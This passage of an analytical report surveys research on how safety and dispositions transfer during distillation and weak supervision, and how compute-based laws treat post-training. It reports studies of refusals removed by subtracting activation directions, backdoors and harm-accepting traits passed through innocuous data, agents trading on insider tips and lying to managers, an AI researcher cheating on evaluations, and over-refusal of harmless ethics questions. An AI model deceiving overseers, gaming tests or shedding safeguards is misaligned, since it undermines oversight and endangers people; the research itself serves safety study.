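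Both methods train on the teacher's probabilities, which the owner of a closed model can withhold. Safety can sometimes transfer through the teacher's text alone. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), safety examples written by a small Qwen3 model reduced the unsafe behavior of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 14.3 percentage points. But training on safety data from another model family consistently damaged reasoning, by up to 22.6 points. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a larger or more capable teacher did not necessarily produce a safer student.

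A distiller who wants refusals can therefore probably get them, but has to plan for them and test the result. A company that copies a model for its coding ability will have few refusals in its data.

### Learning the conclusion without the restraint

Safety also includes what a model leaves out of an answer. Pan, Liang and colleagues studied this with questions about when it is right to treat groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as its director of religious education, but a software company should not consider ethnicity when it hires an engineer. Many chatbots handle such cases badly because their safety training makes them cautious about the whole subject.

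*DART* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to write short explanations of the correct judgments and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them. Accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, but 435 of the student's 1,624 explanations (26.8%) were more harmful than those it gave before training. In the diocese example, the student now correctly approved the preference but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The teacher's explanations showed the same kinds of harm on only 2.0% of prompts.

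Pan and colleagues interpret this as the student learning the teacher's reasoning without its implicit constraints. The teacher had its own safety training and an instruction not to repeat hateful content. The student was trained only on explanations that happened to comply with both, and had to infer the limits from them.

The 26.8% figure should be read with some caution because the DeepSeek model that taught the student also judged which explanations had become worse. But its verdicts agreed reasonably well with those of human reviewers, and using GPT-4 as the judge hardly changed the final results. In most of the serious cases, the student no longer pointed out a harmful assumption that it used to notice. After further training on safer explanations, the number of harmful cases fell from 435 to 119, with no loss of accuracy.

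### A disposition in correct science answers

In these studies, safety disappeared or had to be taught deliberately. Tang and Yen (*Imprinting*, 2026) found that a teacher model's attitude to harm can pass to a student model through correct answers to ordinary science questions. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B that differed in this attitude and as little else as possible.

Both versions trained on the same 22 short scenarios. In one, where a planned change carries a two percent chance of injury, the harm-avoiding version learned to delay the change until the risk is gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. To make each tendency robust, the training also pushed the model's internal activity toward the opposite choice, so the model had to learn to resist.

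Tang and Yen measured the result with ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent must choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-accepting version in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding version in 56.3%. The knowledge and refusals of the two modified versions barely changed.

All versions of the teacher then answered science, engineering and other technical questions. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version had answered it correctly at least once, and they used only correct answers. The training sets therefore covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students were an older Qwen model and two models from other companies, Mistral's Ministral and IBM's Granite. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each student avoided harm.

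| Student | Before | After harm-accepting teacher | After ordinary teacher | After harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Every student model followed its teacher. The largest difference was in Qwen2.5-7B, which avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from one teacher and 31% after learning from the other. The average gap over three runs with different random seeds was smaller (55.5% and 32.3%), but still large for training data that never mention the choice between a goal and someone's safety.

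Some of the change is general caution. The harm-avoiding teacher also made its students less willing to pursue their goals when only property was at risk, though the effect was smaller.

The result also depends on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers, the Qwen student's figures were 44.3% and 30.8%, but the Granite student's figure was about 31% with either teacher. The Mistral teachers differed from each other almost as much as the Qwen3 teachers had, and Tang and Yen do not know why less of the difference carried over to the students.

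### Why refusals did not follow

On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the students' refusals showed no consistent relation to which teacher they had. But the two Qwen3 teachers complied with nearly the same share of HarmBench requests, 5.5% and 5.0%, so there was hardly any difference for the students to inherit. The result is therefore only weak evidence that dispositions transfer but refusals don't.

The Qwen2.5-7B result is more informative. After learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, the model avoided harm in its own decisions far more often than before. But after the same training run, it complied with 22.0% of HarmBench requests, up from 12.5%, although its teacher complied with only 5.0%. Ministral and Granite became somewhat better at refusing, so this loss of refusals is not inevitable.

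### The tokens that carried the difference

Tang and Yen looked for the signal by giving both teachers the same beginning of an answer and checking which next token each teacher rated most likely. The two teachers usually had the same top token. At about 2% of positions, the teacher that had written the answer rated the token it had used most likely, while the other teacher rated a different one most likely. The tokens at these positions are called divergence tokens.

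Most divergence tokens look innocuous. The harm-accepting teacher diverged on words such as "spread" and "rather", and the harm-avoiding teacher on "hold" and "outcome". The same word could be a divergence token in one place and not in another. For example, "how" was one in only 35% of the places where the harm-accepting teacher wrote it.

Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers but ignored the divergence tokens when calculating how to adjust the weights. For Granite, the difference between the two students fell to 9.5 percentage points, compared with 26.1 when they ignored the same number of random tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 27.1 to 19.6. The divergence tokens, 2% of the total, therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the effect in Granite and a quarter in Qwen.

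Paraphrasing did not remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three student models rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained students on the new versions. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The rewriting itself sometimes shifted the students' behavior. When Ministral was the rewriter, the Qwen student avoided harm less after training than before, regardless of which teacher had supplied the answers.

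The effect appeared even when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. The differences were smaller, at 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, but still statistically significant.

### Why later safety training left a difference

A developer might hope that ordinary safety training would erase whatever a student had inherited. Tang and Yen tested this on students of the ordinary teacher and the harm-accepting one, using direct preference optimization on general examples of safer and less safe answers. These are the percentages of cases in which the students avoided harm:

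| Student | Teacher | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Ordinary | 44.7 | 72.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 |

The training made every student safer, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher started out less safe than the others and remained so. This is probably because preference training makes a model safer than it was but does nothing to make two models equally safe. The general examples also mostly cover how to answer harmful requests rather than how an agent should weigh its goal against someone's safety. That mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, though, because examples modeled on ManagerBench did not close the gap either.

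For Granite, the remaining difference matters little in practice. After safety training, the harm-accepting teacher's student avoided harm much more often than the ordinary teacher's student had without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the inherited disposition outweighed the safety training. The harm-accepting teacher's student avoided harm 39.3% of the time after safety training, still less than the 45.6% for the ordinary teacher's student without it.

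The same training was effective at restoring refusals. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench fell from about 21% to 7% after the ordinary teacher and to 4% after the harm-accepting one. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers instead raised compliance to 60% or more and nearly eliminated harm avoidance. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on safe answers doesn't reliably make a model safe.

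### Measuring subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. In the best-known example, by Alex Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a teacher model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more serious traits, including learned capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input), can also transfer this way, but it cannot explain why the transfer is strong in some cases and weak in others.

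In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's lost safety reaches the student by weakening the teacher's refusals in steps. Harmful and harmless prompts produce different patterns of activity inside a chat model, and subtracting the average difference makes the model less likely to refuse. At each step, the team had the weakened teacher answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts and trained the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the answers. They then gave teacher and student 100 harmful requests.

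The transfer ratio is

τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher),

where each term is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The control student learned from the original teacher's answers. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the teacher's loss of safety, and 1 means that it inherited all of it.

| Strength of weakening | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen τ | Llama 2 7B teacher | Llama 2 7B student | Llama τ |
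|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | – | 1 | 2 | – |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 0.32 | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 0.35 | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 0.44 | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 0.61 | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |

At the greatest strength, for example, the Qwen ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. Llama's student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen's student became less safe much earlier. König and colleagues suspect Llama's original safety training was more robust. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled, so 0.25 is the more reliable estimate for Llama.

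This experiment shows that a change in refusals can pass from teacher to student through harmless answers, at least when the two share a base model. It also shows that distillation doesn't always do much damage by itself, because the control students barely changed. Those students were trained on their own original model's answers, which were unlikely to change them much.

For Tang and Yen's experiment, we can similarly divide the difference between two students by the difference between their teachers. With the Qwen3 teachers, the result is about 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.62 for Granite, averaged over three runs, and 0.48 for Ministral in its single run. With the Mistral teachers, it ranges from 0.01 to 0.51. These figures concern a different trait and include both an increase and a decrease in safety, so we should not rank them against those of König and colleagues. But a large transfer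 evidently does not require a shared base model.

Other work also finds transfer between different models, though it is usually weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for particular trees and colors passed between small models of different sizes and from different developers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that training on the teacher's text pushes the student in that direction. On this account, part of the direction is specific to each model, so the teacher's text pushes a different model less reliably.

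### What decides whether a trait carries over

How much harmful behavior a student model picks up from its teacher depends heavily on the training questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teacher then answered harmless prompts, and the researchers filtered out harmful answers and trained a student, which started as a copy of the original safe model, on the rest. The original model gave harmful but coherent responses 6.7% of the time, and the teacher did so 83.3% of the time. The student's rate was 57.6% after training on answers about a broad range of subjects, but only 25.6% after training on over six times as many answers to math problems.

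Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which behavior transfers and the data determine how much. They tested this by having the harmful teacher supply probabilities for textbook mathematics solutions, which neither model had written. The student's rate of harmful responses still rose to 21.8%. There was nothing wrong with the training text, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

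The student's earlier training also matters. An aligned teacher restored a harmful student almost to its original state, while a harmful teacher made a safe student only partly harmful. This is probably because the students had gone through extensive safety training before the team made them harmful, an explanation Askin and colleagues also suggest. A base model without that training might not respond as well to an aligned teacher.

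These results suggest how a student model can lose refusals and pick up a disposition from its teacher at the same time. Training moves the student toward the teacher wherever they would continue the text differently, and a disposition may affect thousands of small word choices in ordinary answers. Training also alters what the student could already do, and a student trained only on harmless questions gets no practice in refusing. Which effect is stronger depends on the models, the data and even the chat format, so nobody can yet predict the outcome for a new pair of models without testing it.

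A single prediction about "safety" would also be too broad, because distilled models can do better on some measures and worse on others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models revealed private information less often than ordinary chat models did (5.1% of the time versus 22.4% in one test). But they produced more stereotypes and refused too many harmless questions about ethics.

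### Do distilled models lack safeguards?

Anthropic's warning is right about filters and monitoring, which the distiller has to rebuild. It is probably also right about refusals if the distiller copies only useful answers and does nothing else. But a company that distills a model usually trains it further before release. Z.ai has been accused of distillation, yet its GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, which a model with no safety training would be unlikely to do. Preference training restored most of the refusals in Tang and Yen's student models, so a distiller whose model lacks refusals has probably chosen not to spend much effort on them.

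It is unknown whether any of Claude's dispositions reach the models trained on its answers. The distillers had only text to learn from, trained their own base models, and mostly wanted coding and agent skills. If coding and agent data are like mathematics data, they would transfer less of Claude's dispositions than general conversation would. Tang and Yen's results show that substantial transfer can still occur under these conditions. But the two researchers deliberately made their teachers different, and natural differences between companies' models may be smaller or harder to pass on.

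For premise 4, this means that a distiller cannot assume the student will inherit the teacher's safety, or that it will inherit only capability. A careless choice of teacher may be the greater danger. A startup could distill a freely available model, check every answer for accuracy and harmful content, and still end up with an agent that is more willing to risk hurting people. Testing whether the agent refuses harmful requests might not reveal this, since Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher refused almost as reliably as the original. The startup would have to test how the agent acts when its goal conflicts with someone's safety.

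## Whether weak supervisors can add safety, or take it away

Direct-OPD trains a larger model on a small model's policy shift, by rewarding the tokens that became more likely during the small model's own training. If that training taught the small model to solve equations, the larger one moves toward solving equations. If it taught the small model to refuse dangerous requests, the larger one should refuse more of them, and if it weakened the small model's refusals, the larger one should become more willing to help with such requests. The method doesn't check whether the shift is safe. Preference signals have the same limitation, because they record only that somebody judged one answer better than another.

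This symmetry is an inference from the formula, since Feng and colleagues and the teams that refined their method measured skill, not safety. Askin and colleagues offer some indirect support, having found that the teacher determines which behavior a student picks up. But their teacher and student were the same size, and the teachers in *Imprinting* were larger than their students, so neither experiment used a small model to change a large one.

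If the inference is right, premise 4 depends on what the small model's developer trained it to do. Most ready-made helpers learned from mathematics problems, so their shifts probably have little effect on refusals in either direction. A group that wants a safer model would need a helper trained for safety.

### Refusals from a smaller model

Such a helper can work very well on simple requests. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), Chen, Perin and colleagues used Llama 2, which Meta released as a base model and as a chat model with safety training. At each point in a text, the two versions give different scores to the possible next tokens. The team trained a linear formula to predict the difference from the base model's scores:

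chat scores − base scores ≈ W × (the base model's highest scores),

where W is a matrix of learned numbers. They learned W from the 7-billion-parameter models, then used it to adjust the scores of the 13-billion-parameter base model, whose own weights stayed the same. The formula ignores low scores because models of different sizes agree less about unlikely tokens. These are the results for the larger model, in percent:

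| Model | Harmful responses (AdvBench) | Correct mathematics answers (GSM) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base model | 80 | 6.6 | 23 |
| 13B base model, adjusted with the 7B formula | 0 | 16.8 | 55 |
| 13B chat model | 0 | 32.4 | 71 |

Like the chat model, the adjusted model stopped giving harmful responses entirely. But it achieved only 40% of the chat model's improvement in mathematics and two-thirds of its improvement in truthfulness. Harmlessness therefore transferred more completely than mathematical ability or truthfulness, the opposite of what we would expect from premise 4.

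Chen, Perin and colleagues explain this by arguing that much of alignment is superficial. The base and chat models differ most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where a model starts either to refuse or to help, and a simple formula can predict those differences. Reasoning is harder to copy. When asked for the total price of several dozen pastries of three kinds, the base model just added up the three prices per dozen. With a similar adjustment, it multiplied each price by the number of dozens, as the chat model did, but its total was off by $200.

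The safety test was easy. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, the training data for the formula included 421 of its questions, and the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller one. A safeguard that depends on a few opening words may also be easy to lose. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) notes that further training can weaken an open-weight model's refusals even when the training data are harmless.

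Both teams found cheap ways to repair such damage. Fine-tuning had raised a Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful responses to 96%, and the saved formula lowered it to 8%. Wang and colleagues built a reusable add-on that lowered the rate of harmful responses by 11.5 percentage points on average, more than the 7.7 points that ordinary fine-tuning had added. However, each add-on works only with models of one architecture.

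### Honesty from a smaller model

Honesty during a long task involves more than a few opening words. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, gave AI agents a simulated job managing a firm's investments. In the team version, one agent gathers information, another recommends a trade, and a third decides and reports to management. The agents learn about a merger that is not yet public. Their instructions never tell them to trade on this information or hide it.

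Averaged over seven models, teams traded on the tip in 68% of runs, and in 62% they were still lying about it when a manager questioned them directly. For single agents, the figures were 35% and 31%.

To reduce the lying, the researchers fine-tuned a small model from each family on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading. The student models had similar fine-tuning, then wrote responses to new prompts, and training moved their probabilities for each next token toward the small model's. In the pairs with the largest size gap, a model with 8 billion parameters taught one with 70 billion.

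Honesty fine-tuning alone reduced persistent lying by teams from 62% to 30%, although no training example resembled the test. Onyame and colleagues report that adding the small teacher reduced deception further. Their most striking result was a drop in persistent lying from 80% to 3% in tests where the firm's existence was under threat and the agents were told to act ethically.

That result covers only one of twenty combinations of instructions and pressure, and part of the fall probably comes from the students' own fine-tuning. Three of the seven students were also no larger than their teachers. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a weak supervisor can make a much larger model behave better in a situation that neither saw in training.

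### Cheap alignment without a weaker teacher

Other studies that seem to show weak supervisors adding safety either measure something else or use supervisors that are not weaker than their students.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the policy shift to write training examples. After preference tuning, a 3-billion-parameter model generates responses that favor the tokens the tuning made more likely. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters first learns to reproduce these responses, then learns to prefer them to its own through direct preference optimization. On two tests of instruction following, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 35.2 to 52.7 and Llama 3 8B's from 26.5 to 41.6. Fine-tuning on the small models' ordinary responses raised them only to 35.9 and 27.2.

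This is more encouraging than OpenAI's early experiments, where weak supervisors did worst at predicting which answers people prefer. But the method worked better when the two models were close in size, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.8 after preference tuning, slightly above the larger student's starting score.

The researchers also did not test whether the students refused harmful requests. They did test truthfulness, which hardly changed (from 50.2% to 50.3% for the Qwen student). The students learned to write answers the judges preferred, and the researchers warn that students can inherit the small model's biases in the same way.

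Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) did measure safety in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, but their supervisors were larger than their students. They trained four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In each round, an automated attacker looked for requests the model handled badly, and the model wrote several responses to each. Evaluators with 8 and 13 billion parameters scored the responses for safety and helpfulness, and the researchers used the scores for preference training. The supervision was weak only in that no person labeled the responses.

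Saha and colleagues report an overall safety improvement of 12.41%. Compared with training on about 70,000 human-labeled examples, their method did 17.1% better on collections of harmful requests and 12.3% better on a larger safety benchmark, using 6 to 11 times less data. They also report a 41.2% improvement over the starting models on the harmful requests, but this is partly because the team had first removed the models' existing refusals.

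Their method could be used to add safety or take it away. The team weighted safety at 99% and helpfulness at 1%, but the procedure does not require those weights. They acknowledge that the method "does not prevent misuse if objectives are misconfigured."

The always-refusing teacher in *SafeSteer* is a modified copy of its student, so it is not weaker either. Training needs only 100 harmful requests. It compares teacher and student on 50 tokens typical of refusals, which leaves the student's other abilities almost unchanged. Averaged over seven safety tests, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.8% to 3.5% for Llama 3 8B. The benefit evidently depends on the model, but the method needs so little data that cost is not a good reason to avoid trying it.

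### AI agents as alignment researchers

Someone still has to find a training method that suits the model, which used to take experienced people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten common problems, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

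Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. The agents could not train the model on answers from Claude or any larger model, so most of their methods used the model's own outputs.

For all ten problems, the leading method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

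This comparison favors Claude because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because Claude's score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Claude also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting a method for another chance at a high score, though the team excluded those attempts.

The work was still cheap. A copy of Claude costs about $4 an hour, so five copies working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips. A startup without an alignment team could afford that for each problem it cared about. This narrows the part of the safety lead that comes from knowing how to fix familiar problems.

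Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, Opus scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

Sonnet was only slightly weaker than its student, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index against the student's 158. It had also selected its data by their effect on this type of audit, which may make the 65% look better than it is. The early version of Opus had already been trained on some alignment-relevant data, so 2,400 examples might achieve less on a base model.

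All ten problems have tests that a computer can run. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research also includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even if the AI researcher doesn't sabotage the work or obviously fail to find a solution, its results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. Cheap research makes this worse if it produces results faster than anyone can check them.

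### What the supervisor cannot check

A weak supervisor has a similar difficulty with a more knowledgeable student. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, worried that a strong student might behave well where its supervisor can check and badly elsewhere. They used labels from smaller models, such as GPT-2, to train larger ones to prefer harmless responses, and added a competing objective. In the more realistic version, this was helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm.

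The team then looked at the cases that a student got right without the second objective but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these cases in which the strong model gives the right answer at least 75% probability and the weak model does not, after both are trained on correct labels.

When the models learned to score responses, most deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the smallest supervisor. Deception scores were higher when the student was more capable or the supervisor was less capable. The pattern was the same when the student was trained only on which response the supervisor preferred, without the supervisor's confidence.

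"Deception" is a strong word for this. A more capable student can handle more cases that its supervisor can't, so more of its losses would fall on those cases by chance. Yang and colleagues respond that the score grew faster than the proportion of such cases, and conclude that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

But the cause may not be an intention to deceive. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are often wrong or carry little weight, so they do little to keep the student harmless when another objective conflicts with harmlessness. This could also explain why keeping only the supervisor's correct and confident labels did not help, since that filter removes safety training where the supervisor is ignorant. Adding a model of intermediate ability, which learned from the weak model and then taught the strong one, did reduce the score somewhat.

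Later work mostly treats the problem as error, without assuming intent. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes it as strong models overfitting to mistakes in weak labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) focuses on cases where the strong model is confidently wrong and the weak one is uncertain, which it calls "blind-spot deception."

Weak supervision can also fail under a distribution shift, when new data differ from the data a model learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that students then often perform worse than their supervisors. They propose combining several weak supervisors and learning which to trust, a method that did over 30% better than others on unfamiliar tasks.

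The honesty experiments of Onyame and colleagues are more encouraging, since good behavior spread to an unfamiliar situation. But the researchers could detect this only because they had built a test of that situation and used a 120-billion-parameter model as the judge. A group that evaluates its model with only the weak supervisor would miss the failures that Yang and colleagues describe, whatever causes them. A frontier developer can use stronger evaluators for now, but it will face the same problem if its models eventually know more than its staff and its other models can check.

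### Removing dangerous knowledge

Refusals and honesty affect how a model uses its abilities, but a developer can also try to leave a dangerous ability out, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced the measure as fears grew that AI could greatly increase hacking.

According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

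The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its new hacking ability. It gained 47.7 points over Kimi K3 without the material, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained with it. Most of the improvement probably came from better general programming and problem solving, which Moonshot could hardly remove from a model meant for coding.

The effect on what outsiders can do is even smaller, because another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot.

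Whether someone else's post-training could restore the missing 9.5 points depends on what the base model learned. K3.1 Pro shares its base with Kimi K3, so the removal probably affected post-training more than pretraining. The base presumably retains whatever it learned about computer security from the web, and further training might recover some of it. Moonshot's figures therefore measure how much ability a model loses when its developer stops teaching a subject late in training, rather than how much it would lack if it had never learned the subject.

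Weak supervision should be much less effective when the base model lacks the relevant knowledge, just as it was less effective on the barely pretrained models of Yao and colleagues. A small helper's policy shift can make a correct fact more likely only if the larger model already gives that fact some probability. The helper could instead teach the fact through training examples, but it would have to know the fact itself, and the larger model would need enough examples to learn it.

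O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the removal of knowledge more directly in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models substantially resisted relearning the subject when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtering did not harm their other abilities. But they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering protects less well when a model can search for the missing information.

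Filtering is probably more promising for biology than for hacking. Dangerous work in biology may depend on specialized facts that a developer can leave out without much loss to other users. Finding and exploiting a software flaw, however, takes much of the same understanding of code as fixing it. In both fields, the data has to be filtered before pretraining, so only the developer can do it, not someone who downloads the finished weights.

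## Whether laws based on training compute catch cheap post-training

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mainly use training compute to define which developers must take safety precautions. According to premise 5, a group that cheaply post-trains somebody else's model falls outside these definitions. That is true under nearly every current rule, but the low cost is usually not the reason, since expensive post-training mostly falls outside them too.

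### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

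The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable and poses a "systemic risk." The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mostly concern other matters, such as later deadlines for high-risk uses, and do not affect these thresholds.

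The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model takes over the provider's duties. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

Modifiers often can't know that figure, because many developers keep it secret. If they can't estimate it either, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't. On A100s running at full speed, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about three million GPU-hours and cost about $4.5 million at $1.50 an hour.

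The European Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also reasoned that a modification above the threshold would probably involve a lot of new data and create risks that the original provider could not have foreseen. It conceded that few modifications may currently qualify and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the rule's narrow reach as an advantage, since most people who fine-tune a model will have no new obligations.

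An outsider who downloaded the Olmo 3 base model, which took 47 days to train, and repeated the Allen Institute's nine days of post-training would use about 19% of the original compute, well under the one-third threshold. Recipes that use less compute would change an outsider's legal status only if ordinary post-training grew much larger. If leading developers came to spend half as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, an outsider who copied them would become a provider, but one who used a small helper model would not.

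### The calculation

The Commission's guidelines include a formula for estimating compute from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed actually used. For the transfer by Feng and colleagues, with eight A100s running at full speed for four hours, this gives

8 × 14,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 1 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

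The table compares this with larger versions of the same project. The third row assumes compute grows in proportion to the student's size, so it represents a student with about 7 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Kimi K3. The fourth row assumes the helper has to grow just as much.

| What is counted | FLOP, at most | Times below 10²⁵ (EU) | Times below 10²⁶ (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|
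| Transfer alone | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 278,000 | 2.8 million |
| Transfer and the helper's own training | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| Transfer alone, student 1,000 times larger | 3.6 × 10²² | 280 | 2,800 |
| Transfer and helper's training, both 1,000 times larger | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 17 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter student | 1.2 × 10²² | 870 | 8,700 |

Only the fourth row comes near a threshold. It exceeds the EU's fallback figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴, but the helper's training probably does not count. The European Commission lets developers exclude the compute used to train a distillation teacher or an auxiliary model such as a reward model. In Direct-OPD, the helper's two copies supply the reward, so they seem to fit this exception. If they do, the part of the recipe that uses the most compute would not count toward the threshold, however large it is.

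This exception is reasonable for its original purpose, because a developer may use a single reward model for many products, and counting its training each time would greatly overstate how much compute went into any one of them. The guidelines do count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data that the developer later discards. If the student generates the responses it trains on, the compute used to generate them counts toward the total, and the 32 GPU-hours already include it.

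The transfer also falls far below the one-third threshold when we compare it with the student's own training. One of the Commission's examples of a small general-purpose model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines do not name the model, but the numbers match Alibaba's description of Qwen3-1.7B, which Feng and colleagues improved. A third of its training compute is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3,400 times what the transfer used. Even if the helper's training counted, the threshold would be 21 times the total.

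### California's two definitions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. The law defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total, so a company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model.

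But the duties apply only to a "frontier developer," which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as someone who has trained a frontier model and personally used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Suppose one company published the base model in the example above and another did the reinforcement learning. The finished model would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to report on it.

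A court might instead count the compute from the original training run toward whoever modifies the model, since the rule for counting compute mentions both the original run and the modification. Then anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a laptop would become a frontier developer, which would fit poorly with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

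A frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

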